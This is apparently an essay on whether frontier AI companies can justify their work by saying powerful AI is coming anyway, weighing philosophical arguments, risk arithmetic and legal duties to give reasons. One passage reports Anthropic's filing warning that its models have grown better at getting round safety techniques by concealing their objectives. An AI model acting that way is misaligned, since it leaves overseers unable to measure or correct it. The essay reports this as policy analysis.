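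1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. If we take part, the world will be safer than if we stay out.
3. It is permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to do what makes the world safer.
4. So we may take part, and perhaps we should.

The forecast that a technology will be built anyway suggests only that staying out would do no good, which is a weak reason for joining in. The argument for building it depends mostly on the claim that doing so will make the world safer, and on a moral principle that speakers usually leave unstated.

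### Replaceable people

Replaceability is the degree to which others would do the same thing if one actor did not. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that a contract killer could use the same excuse, but he thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it very hard to refute.

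He replies that the scientist has left out most of the consequences. If the scientist turns the job down, he can look for more useful research, which his replacement might never have chosen. Refusing on principle may slightly discredit weapons work among his colleagues, whereas a rival who failed to get the job would just complain about the job market. The scientist can also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, years of pretending may corrupt the rest of his life.

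Glover accepts that these side effects will not always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still do more good by taking the job. But he adds that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A leading AI company is more like Russell than the obscure scientist. If it shut down its most profitable work because it thought it too dangerous, legislators and its rivals' employees would notice.

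Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, gave a stronger version of the scientist's excuse. George is an unemployed chemist in poor health with small children. An older colleague offers him a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. George objects to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously. So George can say that taking the job would make things better, and a safety-focused AI company says the same about its own work.

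A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams doubts that this is right, and doubts even more that it is obvious. He thinks each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others do. According to Pomona College's course notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), his complaint is that utilitarianism holds us responsible for too much, including other people's actions.

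The comparison with George makes a frontier company look better than it is in one respect. George would help by slowing the work down, because he is less enthusiastic than the chemist who would replace him. A company that trains some of the best models in the world is more like a George who becomes the laboratory's star researcher and hopes to improve its safety rules. Taking the job might still be the better choice, but he could no longer defend it by saying that he slows the work down.

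### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the forecast and the claim to be safer depend on each other. Suppose powerful AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if others build it without our company, and a 9 percent risk if our company takes part. Suppose also that our taking part makes it certain that somebody will build it.

| Chance that AI comes without us | Risk if we stay out | Risk if we join |
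|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 9% | 9% |
| 80% | 8% | 9% |

If others are certain to build the technology, joining them lowers the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent. If there is only an 80 percent chance that they would build it without us, the risk without us is 0.8 × 10 = 8 percent, and joining raises it to 9 percent. In general, suppose others would build the technology with probability p, and the risk is r if they build it without us and s if we join. Joining then lowers the risk only when p is greater than s/r. A company that claims it would cut the risk from AI by a tenth therefore has to be more than 90 percent sure that AI is coming anyway. A company that could halve the risk would only need to be more than 50 percent sure.

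So "probably inevitable" may not be enough. But the example is unfair to a company that is one of many, which wouldn't turn an 80 percent chance into a certainty. If its entry raises the chance only from 80 to 82 percent, the risk is 0.82 × 9, or about 7.4 percent, compared with 8 percent if it stays out. Joining increases the risk only if it raises the chance from 80 percent to more than about 89 percent. The first company to show that a technology works may well have that large an effect, but the sixth company to enter probably won't.

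If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a single percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls it a mistake to ignore small chances when they affect very many people, and says that a nuclear engineer should not disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Nobody can estimate the risk from superintelligence to within a percentage point, so even a company that does the calculation honestly could easily be wrong about whether its involvement raises or lowers the risk.

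The example also leaves out the benefits. In the earlier case, where joining turns an 80 percent chance of the technology into a certainty, the chance that it arrives and goes well rises from 72 to 91 percent, while the chance of catastrophe rises from 8 to 9 percent. Joining is worthwhile unless a catastrophe would be more than 19 times as bad as success would be good. If staying out would only delay the technology, however, the company can count only the benefits lost during the delay in favour of joining.

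For anyone who says that AI is coming regardless, its benefits are an awkward argument for building it. Parfit imagines a hundred trapped miners whom four rescuers, including me, can save. If a fifth person is ready to take my place, I should go and save ten people elsewhere, because the miners will live without my help. By the same reasoning, if other companies would build AI anyway, they would also bring most of the cures it makes possible, and a company can take credit only for what it adds.

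Even if a technology is certain to arrive, our effect on when it arrives can mean that we should not build it. If staying out would delay it by five years, and safety research in that time would cut the risk from 10 to 7 percent, we should stay out. We should also stay out if joining would make everyone hurry too much. Suppose our example lowers the risk by one percentage point, but the rush we cause raises it by two. The risk is then 11 percent if we join, compared with 10 percent if we don't, so even a certain forecast that the technology will arrive can't justify joining.

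### Harm that several companies do together

So far we have compared one company's choices while holding everyone else's fixed. Parfit argues that this is sometimes a mistake. In his simplest case, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the harm would have happened without it.

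To keep innocent people out of the set, Parfit counts only the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In his example, X has tricked a man into drinking a slow and painful poison. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man at once. Parfit thinks Y should do it, and that X is the only real murderer, because Y would have left the man alone if X had not poisoned him.

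A safety-focused AI company would like to be in Y's position, making the best of a danger that others have created. Whether it is in that position depends on what it would do if the others stopped. If it would stop too, it has a good case for blaming them, but if it would carry on, it is more like one of the two people with guns. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI seemed impossible doesn't settle the question, because the others stopping is a different condition.

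The companies may instead be in an assurance game, in which each would stop if the others did. Parfit says that in such cases a person who has chosen the best act open to him alone may still have failed to do what he ought. He should also have asked whether he belonged to a group that could do better together, and persuaded the group to do so if he could. Amodei was still arguing against a slowdown in January, but since September he has campaigned for one, which is the kind of effort Parfit's view requires.

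Glover makes a similar point about harms that come in degrees. A hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but each bowl holds only a hundred, so the villagers go hungry again. Glover thinks each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. If ten companies each bring dangerous AI forward by five weeks, together they take away nearly a year in which people could have prepared, though each might call its own five weeks trivial. This holds only where the effects add up. If a company does what another would have done that month, it brings nothing forward.

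### Does inevitability excuse anyone?

A company might make the broader defence that history determines what everyone does, so nobody can be blamed. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin attacked this idea in *Historical Inevitability* (1954), which he had delivered as a lecture titled "History as an Alibi", according to a bibliography at Wolfson College, Oxford. He thought that praise and blame would make no sense if people could never have acted otherwise, and he suspected that many found this comforting. Isaac Deutscher (1955), a Marxist historian sympathetic to some of the theories Berlin attacked, agreed that people use inevitability as a "moral alibi". He also admired a remark by the American judge Louis Brandeis, quoted by Berlin, that "the irresistible is often only that which is not resisted".

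The historian E. H. Carr thought Berlin had confused cause with responsibility. In *What is History*, Carr imagines an acquaintance called Smith, who usually chats about the weather but greets you one morning with a stream of abuse. You would look for a cause, such as trouble at home, but you might still hold Smith responsible, because "cause and moral responsibility are different categories". For Carr, responsibility depends on whether some outside force compelled Smith or the behaviour came from Smith's own personality.

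In *Mr Carr's Big Battalions*, Berlin (1962) still listed determinism and moral judgement among his differences with Carr. The dispute hardly matters for an AI company, because neither man would clear it of responsibility. Berlin would deny that the outcome was fixed, and Carr would say that explaining a decision does not excuse it. Competition might count as an outside force if it left the company no choice, but the pauses of 2026 show that it leaves some. In promising to stop under certain conditions, Amodei also assumes that Anthropic can.

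Carr was relaxed about the word "inevitable". He admitted that he had once used it to describe a clash between the Bolsheviks and the Orthodox Church, and that "extremely probable" would have been wiser. He also thought historians could treat past events as settled, although people at the time could not because their options were still open. Someone who writes about the future of AI the way a historian writes about the past claims a certainty that only hindsight provides.

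Another of his examples bears on Amodei's claim that powerful AI arguably became inevitable when humans learned to control fire. A driver who has been drinking, in a car with bad brakes, kills a man called Robinson, who is crossing the road at a blind corner to buy cigarettes. Two visitors insist that smoking caused his death. In a sense they are right, but an inquiry looks for causes that help to prevent the next accident, such as the drink, the brakes or the corner. The control of fire is a cause of AI in roughly the way that smoking was a cause of Robinson's death, while decisions about when to train and release a model are more like the brakes.

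### Anthropic's "Race to the Top"

Anthropic makes the whole argument, including the claim that its work makes the world safer. Askell and colleagues argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. They add that commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission because it lets the company do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

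That influence matters because building a safer system does not remove the more dangerous ones. I assumed a single overall risk in the worked example, but suppose instead that our company's AI carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe while its rivals' AI still carries 10 percent. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5 percent, which is higher than if the company had built nothing. To bring the total below 10 percent, the company would have to roughly halve its rivals' risk, either by changing how they work or by using its own AI to defend against theirs.

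Amodei claims both effects. He says carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, and he calls the effect on rivals a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract talented people, so competitors copy them, and detailed public reports on risk help society oversee the whole industry. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

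His main evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers. But he doesn't name the practices in that passage or say what the rivals then did, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

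In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and later that month the White House accord called for similar steps across the industry. This is what a race to the top should look like, although the accord isn't binding and the government may have had its own reasons. But competitors may also have learned that such promises are negotiable from Anthropic's retreat in early 2026 from its commitment to stop developing certain dangerous models.

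Amodei writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, but he openly acknowledges its main difficulty, which is that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy", and says that it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but they don't show whether the world is safer than it would have been without Anthropic, because a company can make real sacrifices and still speed up its rivals more than it improves them.

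### Acts that nobody may do

Some critics reject the calculation altogether. They hold that nobody may build a machine with a substantial chance of killing everyone, whatever others are doing. They argue that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him yourself, even if your method is slightly less likely to work.

Defenders of Anthropic reply that the cases differ because Bob lives if nobody attacks him, whereas a company that stays out of AI may leave the danger in place and lose any chance to reduce it. They add that if everyone who worries about the risk avoids the leading companies, people who don't worry will do the work. Critics can answer that this is still an argument for helping to do something terrible, and that a general who calls war inevitable is likewise giving himself permission to start one.

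Glover discusses a similar refusal by the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not with his help. Glover admires people who live by this principle but thinks that doing so can be a mistake, because their refusal to take part in a wrong may leave others worse off. He also objects that absolute prohibitions are hard to justify without appealing to intuition or authority, and that covering every case would take a very long list of them.

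Williams also describes a case in which refusing is much harder to defend. A captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim will shoot one. Many people who would tell George to refuse the weapons job think Jim should accept. One difference between Jim's case and AI is that the captives understand the offer and are begging Jim to take it, while most of the people AI puts at risk have had no say in whether a safety-focused company should build it on their behalf.

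The critics also have an argument from consequences. People are bad at calculating risks when one answer could make them rich, and a company with billions of dollars in revenue has a strong incentive to conclude that its participation lowers the risk from 10 percent to 9. A firm rule protects against that temptation, but the critics still need evidence because they have to say how much risk is too much. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and if he is right, the rule might not apply to his company.

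### The evidence that matters most

Better evidence for the forecast would add relatively little to Anthropic's case for taking part. If Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals would almost certainly carry on for the next few years, and as one of several companies it probably does little to raise the chance that somebody builds powerful AI. A company that uses the forecast to argue against a halt by everyone needs far more evidence for it, because the example's break-even point then matters a great deal.

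The claim to be safer needs evidence too, but outsiders can already check part of it by running the same tests on several companies' models. Askell and colleagues also promise that Anthropic will report where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended. Such tests cannot measure the risk from a future superintelligence, but they can at least show whether a company that calls itself careful performs better than its competitors today.

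A company's effect on the race most needs public evidence, because speeding up the race can make its work a net harm even if its forecast is true and its product is safer. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field but doesn't estimate by how much. Anthropic could publish an estimate, along with the practices that candidates named, when rivals adopted them, and any launches it brought forward to keep its lead. Only the rivals could say which of their own launches they hurried in response.

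## Rules that already demand reasons

No American law makes Anthropic or its rivals publish an estimate of how much they speed each other up. But in some other fields, people who want to do something risky have to give their reasons before they start, and a common one is that it would happen anyway. Judges who have examined this argument have mostly treated it as a factual claim that needs evidence.

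### Coal from somewhere else

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it, and to publish the results. They must also compare the action with alternatives, including doing nothing. The Act allows an agency to choose the most harmful option, provided it discloses rational reasons for its choice.

In 2010 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, defended four coal leases in Wyoming by comparing them with doing nothing. The leases would extend the lives of two mines that together produced about a fifth of America's coal. Burning their coal would release 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6 percent of the country's emissions in 2008. But the bureau concluded that refusing the leases would not reduce emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of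 coal.

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this reasoning in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (Briscoe, 2017). The bureau had produced no data on how much coal other mines could supply or at what price. It had itself written that the replacement coal would cost more, and a government forecast it relied on elsewhere showed Americans burning less coal when the price rises. In the forecast's high-cost case, coal was 52 percent more expensive in 2030 than in the main case, and consumption was 16 percent lower.

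The bureau's mistake was to assume, without evidence, that other mines would replace all of the coal. The court could reject that assumption without finding that none of the coal would be replaced. Even if other mines had replaced 90 percent, refusing the leases would have prevented about 38 million tons of carbon dioxide from coal each year, minus the emissions from any other fuels used instead. A company that says its rivals would carry on without it can make the same mistake if its departure would still delay powerful AI by, for example, three months.

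The environmental groups won without giving the bureau any evidence for their own view of the coal market, because the bureau's decision depended on an assumption it could not support. On appeal, Wyoming's lawyers offered a better argument, that the replacement coal would come from the same region and cost no more. Briscoe disregarded it because the bureau had not given that reason when it made the decision, and lawyers cannot supply an agency's reasons afterwards.

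The penalty was mild, however. The court told the bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in place, and companies were already mining under three of them.

The Supreme Court has since made it easier for agencies to defend their studies. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The Court told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and in how much detail, and held that the agency in that case did not have to study the oil wells and refineries that the railway might encourage. It also said that a gap in a study is not enough to cancel a project unless filling the gap might have changed the agency's decision. The Wyoming case would probably be harder to win today. But agencies must still act reasonably and explain what they do, and the bureau had given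 the judges almost no analysis to defer to.

Brian Preston, chief judge of the Land and Environment Court in New South Wales, Australia, went further in 2019. Gloucester Resources wanted to open a coal mine in the state and argued that if it couldn't, another mine would supply the coal. Preston found this speculative, and added that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical project might cause the same one. His reasoning comes close to the moral view that doing harm is not excused by other people's readiness to do it.

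None of these duties applies to a company that trains a model on its own computers. The American Act binds federal agencies, and Gloucester Resources had to justify its mine to a court because it needed permission to dig. AI developers in the United States don't need permission to train. Coal also has a market price and decades of data on how demand responds to it, but there are no such data on how much later a rival's model would arrive if Anthropic closed.

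### China and India as a reason not to act

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Environmental Protection Agency made an argument much like the one about AI rivals. Several states had sued the agency for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency replied that its refusal caused them no harm that a court could remedy, partly because growing emissions from countries such as China and India would outweigh any American cut.

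The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a reduction in American emissions "would slow the pace of global emissions increases, no matter what happens elsewhere". He argued that governments seldom solve an enormous problem in one step, so a small step can be worth taking. The Court also held that the agency could refuse to decide whether the gases were dangerous only if it gave reasons based on the Clean Air Act, the law it was supposed to apply. The agency had instead listed policy reasons for waiting, including the need to negotiate with developing countries.

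Chief Justice John Roberts, who dissented, thought the states had not shown that regulating new American cars would save any of their coastline. He and Stevens were arguing about who may bring a lawsuit, so the majority did not rule that futility is always a bad reason for inaction. The agency returned to a similar argument in February 2026, when it withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. It said that even ending all emissions from American vehicles would not materially change the global climate.

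Futility is a weak argument against cutting emissions because if one country emits a ton less and the others do not change, the world emits a ton less. An AI race may not work that way. Stevens's reasoning supports the claim that a partial delay is worth having, but it does not address the fear that a careful developer's slowdown would let a reckless one take the lead.

### Radiation and the case for starting at all

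Radiation regulators, unusually, start by asking whether an activity should happen at all. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries build into their laws, sets out three principles. A practice must do more good than harm, the people in charge must keep exposure as low as they reasonably can, and no individual may receive more than a set dose. A well-run practice with tiny doses still fails the first principle if its benefits don't justify the exposure. European rules, for example, ban manufacturers from adding radioactive material to toys or jewellery.

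In Britain, regulations from 2004 prohibit any new type of practice involving radiation until the government has decided that its economic, social or other benefits outweigh the harm it may do to health. The Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for such a decision on new reactors. In October 2010 the energy secretary, Chris Huhne, decided that two designs, Westinghouse's AP1000 and Areva's EPR, were justified. He published his reasons, in which he weighed low-carbon electricity and a more secure supply against the small expected radiation doses, the risk of accidents and the waste. Parliament approved the decisions, and a third design, Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR, went through the same process in 2014 and 2015. Of the three, only the EPR is under construction in Britain.

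The minister in this process has to find that the practice itself does more good than harm, so "France will build reactors anyway" would be a poor argument. A similar rule for AI would require somebody to make the case, before work began on a new class of models, that it would do more good than harm. Rivals' actions would matter only if they changed the benefits or the harm.

The comparison fails because the risk of losing control of a superintelligence has no unit of measurement like the one for radiation. Regulators can estimate a dose of radiation and compare it with a limit, which for a member of the British public is 1 millisievert a year from such practices. The average person there receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources, mostly natural ones. For AI, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei has put the chance that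 it destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. No minister would approve a reactor with even a 10 percent chance of doing that, but the estimate is one man's judgement and covers AI in general, not one company's models.

British ministers also judge types of reactor rather than particular builders. Once a design has passed, a company that wants to build one needs many other permits but does not have to explain again why the design is needed. The rules are also gentler on practices that predate them, which governments reconsider mainly when important new evidence appears. If lawmakers copied this leniency in rules for AI, today's models might count as an existing practice.

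### Opinions that need a basis

A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if that document misstated an important fact or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

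In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court considered how much protection the words "we believe" give a company. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact because it turns out to be wrong. But she added that a reasonable investor assumes the company has looked into the matter and that its opinion fits what it knows. If a company writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or knowing that the federal government takes the opposite view, the statement may mislead investors even if the company sincerely believes it.

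Kagan limited the rule. An investor must identify particular facts that the company left out, and the company does not have to mention everything that counts against its opinion. Hedges and warnings elsewhere in the document also affect what a reasonable reader would assume.

Suppose an AI company wrote in its prospectus, "We believe powerful AI will arrive whatever we do." The sentence could be misleading if nobody at the company had ever studied the question, or if an internal analysis had found that the company's departure would delay the technology by a year. Kagan's test therefore covers sincere opinions that the speaker has never checked, which are a common type of inevitability claim and hard to criticise.

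Since 1995, US law has generally protected listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that they label as forecasts and accompany with meaningful warnings. Congress excluded first public offerings from this protection, presumably because buyers know least about a company whose shares have never traded. In those offerings, courts may still decide that clear warnings kept a forecast from misleading anyone.

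These rules protect investors. They cover a statement that a technology is inevitable only if it would matter to someone deciding whether to buy the company's shares, and the remedy is the money that buyers lost on those shares. Someone who owns no shares but fears what the company is building cannot sue under these rules.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. The registration had not taken effect when Anthropic (2026) announced the filing, so the company could still amend the text. About 69,800 of the filing's 240,000 words describe risks, according to Chakravorti (2026).

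Near the beginning of its SEC filing, Anthropic writes that intelligence has become something humans can build. It says it believes abundant AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Under *Omnicare*, that opinion should have a basis. But the opinion is about AI's effect on the economy, and someone could hold it while thinking governments could delay AI by ten years.

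None of the extracts that ABC News and Nolan chose includes a claim that powerful AI would arrive without Anthropic. Lansing's (2026) article about the filing, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, includes the phrase "if powerful AI is coming regardless", but the phrase comes from Claude's constitution. A few extracts cannot show that the claim is missing from such a long document, but they suggest that it did not stand out to journalists looking for statements about danger.

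Anthropic is more explicit about pacing. In passages that Lansing quotes, the company says it will keep calling for industry-wide standards on using AI to speed up AI development, so that capabilities do not outpace safety practices. It warns investors that such measures would apply to Anthropic too and could slow its growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators even if others do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also interprets it to mean that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that rivals will beat the company if it fails to build such AI.

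If that reading is right, Anthropic has described competition to investors mainly as a threat to its business, which is no evidence that governments would be unable to stop every company. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay, which would go ahead whether or not other companies delayed theirs. An investor who relied on Mowshowitz's summary would not have expected that.

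One of the risk factors bears on Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result", as Nolan reports. This could cost investors money, but for everyone else it means that the evidence meant to make the company stop could become harder to collect when it is most needed. The company also says that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

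Lansing looks forward to AI companies' securities filings because in them the companies are "legally bound to tell the whole truth". But companies owe investors only the facts that matter to investors. The government also does not vouch for the filings. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy or adequacy, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

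### A prospectus for everybody else

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants Anthropic to file a "Public Risk Statement" in addition to its prospectus. He argues that the prospectus covers the risks AI poses to shareholders but omits the risks Anthropic's products pose to everyone else. He and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, which records who was harmed and whether a remedy exists. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker who labelled disturbing text. He wants the company to explain who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

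The proposal has some basis in existing law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and as it notes on the cover of the filing, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware, where it is incorporated, requires such companies to report at least every two years on how they have done this. But the report goes to stockholders, and the other people the company affects have no right to receive it. Only stockholders can sue the directors for neglecting the balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

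Chakravorti has found a real gap, but his examples are an awkward fit for a document by Anthropic. The Dutch algorithm was not an Anthropic product, and the Kenyan workers were labelling text for OpenAI. Anthropic could fairly say that it can only report on its own systems. More importantly, even a thorough record of harms and remedies can leave out why the company builds AI and whether anyone could stop it. Environmental law addresses that part of the gap by requiring a comparison with doing nothing, and a public risk statement could include the same comparison.

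### What AI laws ask for

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. The biggest companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. California's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation. A company can comply without saying why it is developing the model.

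Lansing is startled by a bill that Anthropic has reportedly been showing to members of Congress. It would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing "more than 50 people". The number probably comes from SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

The European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks, but not to justify building them. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, comes much closer to requiring a justification. Before a company puts such a model on the market, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes its "reasons for proceeding". These have to cover why it considers the risks acceptable, how it made the decision, and the foreseeable conditions under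 which its justification would no longer hold. Company statements about inevitability most often leave out the last of these. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

Still, the code only requires a company to explain why its model's risks are acceptable. The company could do that without mentioning its rivals. If it did claim that they would build the same thing, its reasons would go to a regulator, and the public would get a summary at most.

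In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI set itself a rule for claims of this kind. It said it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones, but would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess whether it would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The Bureau of Land Management skipped roughly this work. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a promise like this can now have legal force in California.

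Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, describes three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, a power that, according to Amodei's January essay, nobody could usefully exercise. As Transformer describes them, none of the bills would make a developer explain why it is building the technology.

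Amodei's own proposals have the same gap. In June he called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. He compared this with the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs, but the drug rules go further than he seems to intend. Since 1962, American drug makers have had to show that a new medicine is effective as well as safe. They cannot get approval by pointing out that a competitor would sell it anyway. All four of Amodei's tests are for harm, and a developer would face them only after deciding to train the model.

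| Rule | Who gives reasons, and to whom | What the reasons must show | If they are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental law | A federal agency, to the public | A reasonable comparison with alternatives, including doing nothing | A court can send the decision back, and sometimes cancels the project |
| UK radiation law | An applicant to a minister, who publishes the decision | Benefits that outweigh the harm to health | Nobody may start the practice |
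| US securities law | A company, to investors | A basis that fits the opinions it states | Buyers can recover losses on their shares |
| California's SB 53 | A developer, to the public and the state | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Up to a million dollars for each violation |
| EU code of practice | A company that has signed, to the AI Office | Why the risks are acceptable, and what would change that | The regulator can investigate under the AI Act, and may impose a fine |

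### Why an essay escapes

Most of these duties arise from an act or an offer, such as a lease, a reactor project, a sale of shares or the release of a model. An executive can publish an essay saying that a pause is infeasible without triggering them, even if legislators give the essay more weight than any official filing.

A few rules do cover ordinary public statements. Investors in a publicly traded company can sue over a misleading statement in an interview or an essay, but under the main rule against fraud, Rule 10b-5, they must show that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. That could cover a careless claim that a company knows how to build superintelligence safely.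 It probably wouldn't cover a claim that no government could halt AI, because that claim is about politics rather than the company's models.

American lawmakers would struggle to extend these rules much further. The First Amendment strongly protects opinions on public questions, and courts are suspicious of laws that compel people to speak. A law requiring Amodei to defend his views on treaties with China would almost certainly face a court challenge. Lawmakers could more easily attach the duty to something the company wants from the government, such as a licence or a contract, just as Gloucester Resources had to defend its claim about other mines because it wanted permission to dig.

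Witnesses before Congress commit a crime if they knowingly make a false statement about something important to the inquiry. A witness who tells senators that nobody can stop AI, and believes it, is safe from prosecution even if he has never looked into the question. But if his company put the same unexamined opinion in a prospectus, its shareholders might be able to sue.

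## What an adequate public statement would contain

No law specifies how a company should justify the claim that nobody can stop AI, but the tests in the earlier sections can serve as a checklist for writing or judging such a claim. A minimal answer to each item gives critics something definite to challenge, and a full answer also lets them change one assumption and work out what follows.

| Item | Minimal answer | Full answer | How failure shows |
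|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact version | What would stop, and who would stop it | Also how long for, what "cannot" means, and whether the speaker would want a halt if one were possible | The claim narrows when challenged and widens again later |
| 2. Probability and time span | "Unlikely before 2030" | A percentage, and a second one for the case where governments seriously try | "Inevitable", with no date |
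| 3. Grounds for each premise | One fact per premise that others can check | Sources, the reasoning that links them to the claim, and a reply to the best objection | Plenty of evidence for the easy premise and none for the disputed one |
| 4. The speaker's own effect | An admission that the speaker's choices affect the outcome | Estimates of the outcome with and without the speaker | The company's own plans appear as an outside fact |
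| 5. Financial interest | "A halt would cost us money" | How much, and what the company would gain if only its rivals stopped | Investors read about the interest and legislators don't |
| 6. What would change its mind | One event that outsiders could observe | Several, with the size of the change each would cause | Nobody could ever observe the event |
| 7. What it would do then | Publish a correction | A stated action, trigger and deadline | A promise to stop with no trigger |
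| 8. Review date | A date within a year | Also an archive of old versions, with reasons for each change | The text changes without notice, or never |

### Where answers go wrong

Suppose an executive tells a Senate committee that nobody can stop AI. A senator asks whether Congress could stop the largest American training runs, and he replies that he meant the whole world. She asks about a two-year agreement with China, and he says somebody would eventually break it. He is now defending a claim about a permanent, worldwide halt, which nobody on the committee had proposed. If he opposes a two-year bill the next week by saying "nobody can stop AI", he has returned to the broader claim. The committee could easily spot the switch if he had put in writing exactly what he meant.

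People who want to slow AI down need to be just as exact. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" when people call for pacing, so opponents attack proposals nobody made and supporters promise benefits that wouldn't arrive. The July statement by AI company employees also left readers to work out its premises. A post on the blog Noahpinion identified three: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that an option to slow down is a good way to address them. Someone could accept the first two and reject the third, so each needs its own justification.

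A defeater is useless if nobody outside the company can tell whether it has occurred. "We would reconsider if rival governments sincerely lost interest in AI" fails because nobody can observe sincerity. Amodei's promise to stop has a similar problem, since it depends on a change in Anthropic's beliefs. One check is whether two people who disagree about AI would agree that the event had happened, as they could if China admitted inspectors to a data centre.

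Promises to act are often vague about what would trigger them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, is more specific than most because it links actions to levels of capability. The company will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and at the "Critical" level it must have safeguards even during development. But OpenAI's leaders decide what counts as sufficient, and they can reject the advice of their own safety group.

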